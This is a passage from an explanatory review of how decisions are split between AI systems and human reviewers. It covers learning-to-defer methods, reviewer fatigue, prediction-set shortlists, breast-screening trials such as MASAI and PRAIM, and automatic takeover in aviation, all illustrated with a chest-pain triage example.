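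This result is awkward for the whole approach, because private information is often the reason for asking the physician. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording some of what she knows, for example with a tick box for patients she has treated before. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that if the hospital could record everything she knows, the system might no longer need her. Combining her opinion with the machine's output in every case also uses what she knows, but then she has to see every patient.

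### Careful Judge: learning from each answer

A rejector can also learn while the system is in use. The difficulty is that each update changes the machine, so an earlier safety check may no longer apply. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, address this with a system called CARE, which works with any AI model that answers yes-or-no questions. For each case, CARE does the following:

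1. It corrects the model's probability, using the differences between the model's past answers and people's. Similar cases share a correction. If a driving model misjudged a pedestrian at one junction, a person's answer about that case also changes the estimates for similar junctions.
2. It compares its confidence in the corrected answer with a threshold. The threshold comes from cases that people have already answered, each tested on a version of the correction that had not learned from it. CARE gives these cases different weights, because the ones it chose to send to people are not typical.
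3. If its confidence is too low, a person decides. CARE also sends people some other cases, chosen because their answers should reduce the number of questions later.

The user sets a tolerance, such as 5%, and the probability of a wrong final decision stays at or below it at every step. The proof assumes that new cases come from the same source as old ones and that the human reviewer is always right.

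On videos of workplace hazards, with a tolerance of 5%, CARE sent 21.7% of cases for review, compared with 57.1% for a method that set a safe threshold but did not learn from reviewers' answers. Across four tasks, which also included driving and hate speech, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer reviews than the methods it was compared with. The researchers used the datasets' labels in place of human reviewers, so the tests did not account for reviewers' mistakes or fatigue.

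The 5% error tolerance applies to all decisions together, including those that people make, which count as correct. The machine can therefore be wrong in 6.4% of the cases it decides if people decide 21.7% of all cases, and in 11.7% if people decide 57.1%. Anyone who reads the tolerance as a limit on the machine's own error rate will overestimate the machine's accuracy.

The guarantee also counts every error equally, so it is unsuitable for the emergency department as it stands. If 2% of patients have a heart event, a machine that sends everyone home is wrong 2% of the time and would meet a 5% tolerance without referring any case to a person. The department would need a guarantee on its own losses, or a separate limit on missed events.

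### When reviewers are short of time

So far the cost of a review has been fixed, but it rises on a busy night, because other patients wait longer while the physician looks at one. If the true cost rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the lower range shrinks to between 1.9% and 4.5%. The woman of 58, at 5%, no longer gets a review, because it would improve her decision by only 0.91. The man of 45, at 2.5%, still does, because his decision is closer and a review would improve it by 1.36.

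In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derived the best rule for when a language model should defer to human experts who share a queue of cases. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.25. If delays didn't matter, the model should defer any answer that is less than 75% likely to be right. Because a review also delays later cases, the threshold should be lower, and it should keep falling as the queue grows, until the model keeps even answers that are quite likely to be wrong.

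Fixed thresholds cannot adjust in this way. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts for each reviewer. Moderation systems commonly send a post for review if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. The queue overflows when many borderline posts arrive at once. When few arrive, reviewers sit idle while the machine makes mistakes they could have caught.

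Lykouris and Weng also show that borderline posts are not always the best ones to review. Suppose each post of one type is equally likely to do 0.1 of harm or 0.1 of good. The average is zero, so these posts are as borderline as possible, but a perfect reviewer would improve the outcome by only 0.05 per post on average. In a second type, 95% of posts do 1 of good each and 5% do 10 of harm each. These posts do good on average, so the machine would publish them all. A perfect reviewer would remove the harmful ones, improving the outcome by 0.5 per post on average, ten times as much as for the first type.

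Averages over a long period can also hide a shortage of reviewers on particular days. For example, a physician who could review 600 patients a month cannot review 60 on a single Monday. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) distinguishes balancing people's work over a month from balancing it each day, and limits how many cases each person receives in each batch.

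A person can also save time by reviewing only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied which part that should be. They divided the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and had a language model judge all ten. In their simplest model, a human opinion on an aspect is most useful if that aspect matters to the final score and remains uncertain after the language model's assessment. On about 3,400 conference papers, using 20% to 30% of the human assessments predicted the final score about as well as using all of them. In the emergency department, the machine might ask a physician only whether the patient looks grey, which takes a few seconds.

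### When the machine or the reviewer changes

A machine that learns only from reviewed cases can overestimate its accuracy and keep doing so. Suppose it is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. It has about a one in six chance of getting the first five right, after which it may start answering all such questions alone. Nobody reviews those answers, so the overestimate is never corrected. Saketos and colleagues prevent this by having the system act on a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy, which starts low when there are few reviews and rises only as evidence accumulates.

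Their experiments show why such evidence is necessary. They took 20 answers to each question from a small language model and used the agreement among them as its confidence. On medical exam questions, accuracy hardly varied with the level of agreement unless all 20 answers agreed. Even then, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time, and the smaller 68%. Treating the agreement as a true probability led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best learning method.

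A reviewer's accuracy can also change within hours. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical day's work is 50. They simulated reviewers who improve over the first few cases and then tire. In one version, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% and then falls towards 70%. Once reviewers start to tire, each case the machine defers to them makes them slightly less accurate on later ones. The system therefore counts the cases a reviewer has handled and saves her for those where she helps most. It was more accurate than methods that assume a reviewer's accuracy stays constant, but this was shown only with simulated reviewers whose fatigue followed the assumed pattern.

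In the chest-pain example, if the physician finds 80% of events at the start of a shift and 50% at the end, she should review the 58-year-old woman at the start but not at the end. A department could check for such a drop by comparing her findings at different hours with what happened to the patients.

Because patients also change, one precaution is to send the physician a small random sample of the cases the machine would normally keep. Each of these reviews is a poor use of her time by the earlier calculation, but together they can reveal errors in a group of cases she would otherwise never see.

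### Rare errors that kill

Random samples help little against errors that are very rare and very bad. Suppose a few chest-pain patients have a torn aorta (the body's main artery), which the machine was not built to detect, and the department sets the loss of sending such a patient home at 2,000. If 1 in 2,000 patients has a tear, tears add 1.0 to the risk of discharge. A physician who finds 80% of them would reduce the expected loss by 0.8 per patient. Ignoring false alarms, this is more than the 0.5 loss from each review, so reviewing everyone the machine would send home would be worthwhile. If the rate is 1 in 8,000, the reduction would be only 0.2 and the reviews would not be worthwhile.

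The department's 8,000 records would contain about four such patients at the higher rate and one at the lower. If the department finds two, either rate is plausible, and it cannot tell from the records whether the machine should discharge anyone on its own.

Watching the machine at work is also slow. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the patients it discharges have a fatal condition it missed, the department would have to follow about 30,000 discharges without finding such a case. If the machine discharges 6,000 patients a year, that takes five years, during which the patients and the software will probably change.

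For harms like this, a fixed rule is safer than an estimate. The department can list warning signs, such as sudden tearing pain in the back, and have the machine pass every patient who has one to the physician, even if it estimates only a 0.5% probability of a heart event. Some of these reviews will be unnecessary, and the department has to set aside physician time for all of them in advance, or physicians will not get to them on the busiest nights.

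## Trials of systems that divide cases by risk

A department that sends some cases to a physician has to predict how well she will decide them, and seeing the machine's figure can affect her decisions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how often people decided correctly after seeing each possible figure. They used the results to choose which cases a machine should decide alone, then tested that choice on new people.

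### How accuracy varies with the machine's figure

Participants in this experiment checked whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, estimated by GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024. Unlike the model, participants could search the web. The researchers had calibrated the model's probabilities on about 42,000 statements, 65% of them true.

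V(x) is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly when the machine shows a probability of x. A machine that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The machine should decide alone wherever V(x) is below that chance.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States judged 30 statements each. They earned 35 cents for every correct answer, with a chance of a further $20, and learned the truth after each statement. These are some points on the estimated curve:

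| Machine's probability that the statement is true | Machine alone is right | People who see the figure are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Over all statements, people were right 73.5% of the time and the machine alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But people did better than the machine when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. Their accuracy was equal when the machine gave a statement a 33% or 69% probability of being true. The best design therefore lets the machine label statements below 33% false and those above 69% true, and gives the rest to people.

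The curve also shows how much detail people should see. Suppose half of a batch of statements have a probability of 24% and half have 81%. People who see the separate figures get about 76% right, but they would get only about 63% right if the machine showed the average, 52.5%, for every statement. The estimated curve is convex throughout, so merging figures never helps. The loan specialists did better with a simple "above 50" message, but they had no useful information that their machine lacked, whereas these participants could look things up.

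### Five policies compared

In September 2024, 2,000 other people judged eight statements under each of five policies. The times below are averages over all statements, with those the machine decides counted as zero.

| Policy | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides clear cases, people see its figure for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Machine decides clear cases, people decide the rest without individual figures | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
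| People decide everything and see the figure | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without the machine | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Letting the machine decide the clear cases improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over showing people its figure for every case, and more than halved the time people spent. The best policy, which still used people, was 1.6 points more accurate than the machine alone. A figure near 50% gives little indication of which answer is right, and showing people the machine's figures for the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

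When people had to decide every case, showing them the risk figure improved results by 3.4 points. Showing three risk levels instead of the exact figure made no measurable difference.

The second stage also tested V(x), because the researchers had used the first stage to predict the accuracy of each policy. All five predictions were within 1.6 points. Predictions based only on how well people do without the machine would have had much larger errors. For the lowest of the three levels, that method predicts 61% accuracy, but people who saw the level were right 73% of the time.

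V(x) predicted the policy without the machine least well. It assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people are told, but statements that are easy for the machine are also slightly easier for people, whether or not they see its probability.

### Why people made too little use of the machine

People who saw a confident figure from the machine would have done better to copy it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined the figure with their own evidence, and found that they did worse mainly because they were overconfident in that evidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that people rated as certainly false were true.

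In the fitted model, perfect reasoning would raise accuracy by 2.2 points, and correcting this overconfidence alone would raise it by 1.7. Giving the machine's figure its proper weight would add only 0.1, so telling these participants to trust the machine more would do little for their accuracy. Professional radiologists may differ, since an earlier experiment found that they gave the machine too little weight but were not overconfident.

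People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the machine's rating was certain than when it was 50%. The reduced effort made their own evidence only slightly worse, mostly for statements the machine rated as probably false.

### What changes with a stronger model

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier OpenAI model in mid-2026, and let it search the web. They ran the new model on 5,000 statements and kept the V(x) from 2024, so they needed no new participants.

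Sol alone is right 86.4% of the time. The best policy still gives people 13.9% of the statements, for a gain of 0.4 points, compared with 45.5% and 2.3 points for GPT-4o on the same sample. For most of the statements left to people, Sol's figure is close to 33% or 69%, where people and Sol do about equally well. If people decided everything with Sol's figure in view, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

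These estimates assume that people react to a 70% from Sol as they did to a 70% from GPT-4o, although they might well defer more to a newer model. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and judged the label wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Even so, a designer who fixed the division of work in 2024 would now be asking people to judge many statements for almost no gain. The thresholds can stay the same, but fewer cases fall between them as the machine improves.

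A hospital could use the same method with losses in place of accuracy. It would measure the average loss from physicians' decisions after they see each figure, and compare it with the loss from the machine's own choice. For patients with a 5% chance of a heart event, the machine would order observation, which has a risk of 2.9. If physicians who saw "5%" had a higher average loss than that, counting their time, the machine should place the order itself. This would be hard to measure, because 1,000 such patients would have only about 50 heart events, and if physicians happened to send home five more of the patients who had them, the average loss would rise by 0.4.

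### Evidence for the cases that people keep

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) divided a similar task at Google DeepMind. Raters had to say whether sentences written by Gemini, the company's language model, were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with it.

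The AI rater was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

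The gain of 1.6 points is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the 62% cut-off from the range that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. The human part also took a lot of work, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, or about 1,500 ratings for the 280 sentences.

The people who judged the uncertain sentences followed the assistant too often when it showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence, but overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when it showed only search results and quotations. This fits the fact-checking experiment, in which the machine's probability added almost nothing on uncertain cases. Showing people a relevant quotation lets them judge for themselves, while a verdict that is barely better than a guess can mislead them.

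As raters gained practice, the quotations stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A division of work tested on beginners may therefore need retesting a few months later.

### CoDoC: deferral on old medical records

Medical researchers first tried this kind of division on stored records. Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC, a learning-to-defer system that uses past cases to find the confidence scores at which clinicians judge better than a diagnostic machine.

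On records from British breast screening, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial machines tested.

These savings are simulated. Google DeepMind described the setting as "hypothetical", and no patient's care depended on the system. The clinicians in the records had read ordinary lists of scans, most of them normal. If a machine passed them only the doubtful scans, they might read more carefully, tire sooner or recall more women. The records also contain little information about women whose scans only the machine flagged as suspicious, because nobody called them back for tests.

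### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a division of work between radiologists and a machine in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to reading with a machine (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

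The machine, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. After a first look at a scan that scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas. If the software failed to give a score, two radiologists read the scan as usual.

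The machine thus determined how much human attention each scan received, while radiologists decided whether to recall a woman for further tests. They were instructed to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

| | With the machine | Two readers, no machine |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
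| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is useful only if it changes what happens later. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the machine and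 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the rate of missed cancers by more than 20%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 with AI support against 93 without, but chance could easily explain that difference. The safe conclusion is that Swedish screening can drop the second reader for most scans without a large rise in missed cancers.

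Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The arithmetic shows why this needs some caution:

- with the machine: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- without it: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If a new method found 20 more cancers, all of them harmless, the second figure would become 282 / 375, or 75.2%, but no woman would be better off. In MASAI, the machine did not lead to more diagnoses of the lowest-grade early growths, which is evidence that extra harmless cancers are not the whole explanation. Two years of follow-up is too short to show whether fewer women will die.

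The trial also tested the division of scans together with the scores and marks shown to radiologists. Removing a second reader cannot by itself find more cancers, so the improvement presumably came from the marks, the scores or both. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists less ready to recall women with low-risk scans and more alert with high-risk ones. A hospital that copied the division of scans but hid the scores and marks could not count on the same results.

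A new version of the software might also divide scans differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version from the trial with a newer one on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. An update can therefore change which women get two readers without helping to find the cancers that radiologists miss.

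### PRAIM: radiologists choose whether to use the machine

The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large, but it did not assign scans at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose for each scan whether to use a viewer that included the machine. The machine tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, its "safety net" warned a radiologist who had just judged the scan to be clear.

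The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the machine and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6%.

The adjustment was necessary because the radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing a viewer. Some read the scans tagged normal in the new viewer and the rest in their old software, partly because the new viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. The scans read without the machine therefore included a larger share of suspicious ones. The researchers discovered this during the study and had to change their planned analysis. They gave more weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without the machine, based on which radiologists had read them and whether the machine had tagged them normal.

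| Per 1,000 women | Machine used | Not used | Machine used, adjusted | Not used, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the difference in cancers found and reversed the difference in recalls, so the conclusions depend heavily on it. Scans without the "normal" tag range from slightly unusual to plainly cancerous. If radiologists also chose their viewer by how difficult one of these scans looked, the adjustment would not fully correct for that. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on a comparison where the true effect was zero and got a reassuring 0.8%, but the margin of error, from −9.9% to +11.6%, does not rule out a bias large enough to matter.

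PRAIM also had no results yet on interval cancers. It found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth that may never spread. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The study is stronger evidence that the machine works with many radiologists and five makes of scanner than that it prevents serious disease.

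### The value of reading scans that look normal

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without the machine.

In the group that used the machine, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged "normal". With two readers per scan, that is about 15,500 readings for each cancer, or nearly 170 hours of a radiologist's time at the average of 39 seconds per reading. A screening programme short of radiologists could reasonably decide to use those hours for other work.

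The 20 is a minimum because, without follow-up, nobody knows how many cancers in those scans both the machine and the radiologists missed. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did in the study, even though almost every easy case would be gone from their lists.

None of the medical studies let a machine clear a woman's scan with no radiologist looking at it.

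| Study | Who made the final decision | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Machine or online participant | Correct labels on harmless statements |
| Jain and colleagues | AI rater or a vote of several people | Agreement with careful human labels |
| CoDoC | Nobody, since the cases were over | Simulated errors and workload |
| MASAI | One or two radiologists | Cancers found, and cancers missed over two years |
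| PRAIM | Two radiologists | Cancers found, plus simulated savings |

Even in the fact-checking experiment, the researchers calculated the machine's share of the accuracy from its calibrated probabilities. Of the five, only MASAI has randomised evidence about patients, and it supports removing the second reader from most scans. The case for having no human read a scan still rests on simulation.

### When people know more than the machine

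In all these studies, people and machines had much the same information. The online participants' only extra source was a web search, which GPT-4o lacked. An ideal combination of their answers with GPT-4o's would have been right 75.3% of the time, hardly more than the 74.9% from dividing the cases. Jain and colleagues' raters searched the same web as the AI. Radiologists look at the same images as the machine and usually don't meet the woman whose images they read.

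In the MASAI group screened with the machine, radiologists recalled 1,110 women, 169 of them because of symptoms they had reported rather than anything in the image. A system that decided from the image alone might have recalled none of those 169.

A physician in an emergency department learns much more at the bedside than the record contains, so V(x) has the same weakness as any rule that divides cases using only the record. It averages over all patients with the same figure, including those she knows something extra about. If the machine does better on that average, the rule assigns it all of these patients, including those she would have judged better.

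When the person has private information, V(x) may not have a single value. Suppose a physician can recognise the clear cases herself. When the machine reports a 50% chance of illness for a group of patients, she gets nearly all of them right if half are obviously ill and half obviously well, but does no better than chance if all of them are truly uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues note that their central assumption fails in this situation. It roughly held for their participants, whose unaided answers were only weakly correlated with the machine's after accounting for whether the statement was true.

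A hospital should therefore measure how well its own physicians perform, including separately for patients about whom they are likely to know something extra. If it cannot identify those patients from the record, it can let physicians claim cases before the machine acts, though an overconfident physician would claim too many.

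## Dividing authority within a single decision

A physician who claims a case takes all of it from the machine, but the two can also divide authority within a case. The machine can draw up a shortlist from which she must choose, act unless she vetoes the action, or take over when she runs out of time.

### Choosing from a shortlist

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, call such a shortlist an action set. They build it as follows:

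1. Scale the machine's scores for the available actions so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0.
2. Keep every action whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. With a margin of 0, only the best action remains, so the machine in effect decides alone. With a margin of 1, every action remains and the person has a free choice.
3. Try different margins on real decisions and adopt the one with the best average result.

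In the chest-pain department, the action with the lowest risk has the highest score. With a margin of 0.1, the shortlists would be:

| Patient | Discharge | Observation | Admission | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 58 (5%) | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | Observe |
| Man of 45 (2.5%) | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | Observe or discharge |
| Man of 71 (40%) | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | Admit or observe |

The physician has a choice for the two men, whose cases are close, and none for the woman.

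A drawback of scaling is that every score depends on the worst option. If the department added emergency surgery to the list, with a risk of 60 for the 58-year-old woman, her score for discharge would rise to 0.96 and discharge would enter her shortlist, although it would be no safer than before. A hospital could avoid this by setting the margin in units of loss, for example by keeping every action whose risk is within 1 point of the lowest. This rule gives the same shortlists for these three patients.

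Trying every margin equally often would waste many trials, so the researchers use a faster search. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tries the midpoint of each half several times. It then drops any part that does clearly worse, splits what remains, and repeats with more trials. The search works only if similar margins give similar results. To make sure they do, the machine adds a small random amount to the score of every action except the best, so an action just outside the margin is sometimes included.

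### The wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and their co-authors tested action sets on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of an online game. The map had 100 tiles, some on fire. Each turn, the player put out one burning tile, and the remaining fires could spread to neighbouring tiles. The game faded out the burning tiles that the machine had excluded, and players could not select them.

At the best margin, about 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than players with a free choice and 2.31% better than the machine alone. The score depends on how many tiles catch fire, so they lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than players with a free choice and saved about one in every 43 tiles that the machine would have lost. Most of the benefit came from the machine, which was already much better than unaided players, but the players added a small improvement.

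A well-tuned shortlist should never do worse on average than the person or the machine alone, because margins of 0 and 1 are among the candidates. But the gain over the machine is probably slightly overstated, since the researchers picked the best of about 45 margins using the same games in which they measured the gain. They also used the same margin in every situation, and varying it might do better.

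The researchers had 400 games for each margin. Tuning the margin by trial would be much harder in a hospital, where heart events are too rare for 400 patients to show which margin is better.

### Letting people leave the shortlist

One compromise is to show people the shortlist but let them choose something else. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this with a mandatory shortlist in an experiment where 2,751 people sorted blurred photographs into 16 categories. The machine gave them a prediction set, built from its scores on past cases as described earlier. Some people had to choose from the set, while others could press an "Other" button and pick any category.

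People alone were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the machine's top answer. At every set size worth using, people who had to choose from the set did better than those who could choose outside it.

Choosing an answer outside the set can help only when the right answer is missing from it. Suppose the set omits the right answer for 5 photographs in 100, and someone chooses an answer outside it for 10. The right answer is missing from the set for four of these 10, and she finds it for three. For the other six, the right answer is in the set, and she would have found it for five if she had chosen from the set. She therefore gains three correct answers and loses five.

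The photographs gave people no private information, so they had little reason to choose an option outside the set. A physician may have a very good reason to do so, because she may have learned something from examining her patient that the machine doesn't have.

### When the best action is missing

The main objection to a mandatory shortlist, raised earlier, is that it may omit the best action. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) measure how often a shortlist causes an error by someone who would have been right alone. They assume that a person who finds the right answer in a long list would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it. Under this assumption, the harm is the share of cases in which the person would have been right alone but the shortlist omits the right answer.

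On the same kind of photographs, every restriction caused some of this harm. The sets that gave the highest accuracy also harmed more than 1% of cases, so a designer had to accept lower accuracy to stay below that limit.

Designers can use records of people's unaided answers to limit how often a shortlist omits a right answer the person would have chosen alone. They count the past cases in which the person was right but the shortlist would have omitted the right answer, add 1, and divide by the total number of cases plus 1. They use the shortest lists that keep the result within the limit. With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, the lists may omit at most nine of the right answers people gave.

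Like CARE's error tolerance, this limit counts all mistakes equally. It is also only an average, so the blocked answers could all concern one group of patients.

A shortlist that corrects five bad decisions for every good one it blocks may be worth having, but it will be hard to defend to a patient whose physician's correct choice was blocked. Letting physicians reopen excluded options would protect that patient. However, the photograph experiment suggests that people may do this too often, so a hospital should check how often the reopened option is the better one.

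### How the final say affects effort

The shortlist approach assumes the person's knowledge is fixed, but she may learn less about the case if she expects the machine to decide it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model of this problem.

The hospital gives the final say to either a physician or a machine. The values of the possible actions in a given case are unknown at first. The machine determines them with probability E, its reliability, and then picks the action the hospital prefers. The physician determines them with probability e, her effort, and more effort is a greater burden to her. If only one of them succeeds, the hospital follows that one's choice. If both succeed, the one with the final say chooses. If neither does, the hospital takes a safe default worth 0.

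The physician and the hospital want slightly different things. The hospital's favourite action is worth 1 to the hospital and β to her. Her own favourite is worth 1 to her and α to the hospital. On average, the hospital gets:

- if the physician has the final say: eα + (1 − e)E
- if the machine has the final say: E + (1 − E)eα

If the physician has the final say, she gains 1 − βE by finding out, because otherwise she gets only βE, the value to her of the machine's choice. If she doesn't have the final say, her knowledge matters only when the machine fails, so she gains less, 1 − E. If effort e lowers her payoff by e²/2, she will choose a level of effort equal to her gain in each case.

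With α at 0.9 and β at 0.5, the results are:

| Machine's reliability | Her effort if she has the final say | Value to the hospital | Her effort if the machine has it | Value to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no machine) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The hospital should give the physician the final say unless the machine's reliability is above 0.875. It would be better off with no machine than with one whose reliability is below about 0.89, because the machine's help would not make up for her lost effort.

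These results depend on several assumptions. If the physician worked equally hard under both arrangements, giving the machine the final say would never be worse. If she and the hospital wanted exactly the same thing, it would make no difference who had the final say, though a mediocre machine would still reduce her effort. The model leaves out pay and supervision, which a hospital could use to reward effort directly. It also treats her chance of finding out as independent of the machine's, but in practice both may fail on the same patients.

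Athey and her co-authors also describe an "antagonistic" machine, which is biased towards actions the person dislikes so that the person works harder to avoid them. A hospital would find it hard to defend using such a machine, because patients would get the biased choice whenever the physician learned nothing.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* used a field experiment to test whether people make less effort when the machine helping them is more accurate. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge from 44 job applications whether each candidate was good enough at mathematics. Some had help from a machine they knew was right about 85% of the time, and others from one that was right about 75% of the time. Recruiters with the better machine spent less time on the applications, were more likely to accept its recommendations automatically, and were less accurate.

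The loss of accuracy was small, however. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 74.4% of the time with the better machine, 75.4% with the worse one and 72.3% with none. The better machine alone would have been right 85% of the time. Collins also points out that the instructions described the better machine more favorably, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

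The recruiters had the final say in every group, so the experiment supports the claim about effort but does not test who should have authority. The result gives little reason to use a worse machine, since a firm that cared only about accuracy in this task would have done best to let the better machine decide alone.

### Taking over in the last seconds

Effort cannot help a pilot who has passed out. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet, and the student would have died in less than four seconds if the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System had not rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a climb.

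The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it flies the recovery and then hands back control. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system acts at the last moment before a crash becomes unavoidable, and the pilot can override it.

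The system's requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Because not interfering ranks above preventing collisions, the system leaves the decision to the pilot for as long as the pilot could still avoid the ground. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that stepped in earlier would keep interrupting them.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so one may be older. The counts also don't measure how often the system took over when it shouldn't have, though Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in test flights without a failure.

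The case for automatic takeover is unusually strong here because nobody wants to hit the ground, the pilot rarely knows anything that would make the recovery a mistake, and the manoeuvre lasts only seconds. Few hospital decisions meet all three conditions.

### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. Both carried TCAS, a warning system designed to prevent mid-air collisions by telling one crew to climb and the other to descend.

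About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the cargo crew received one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know what the TCAS instructions were.

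The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS, with one climbing and the other descending, or if both had followed the controller, with one descending and the other staying level. German accident investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Aviation authorities have since made clear that pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller.

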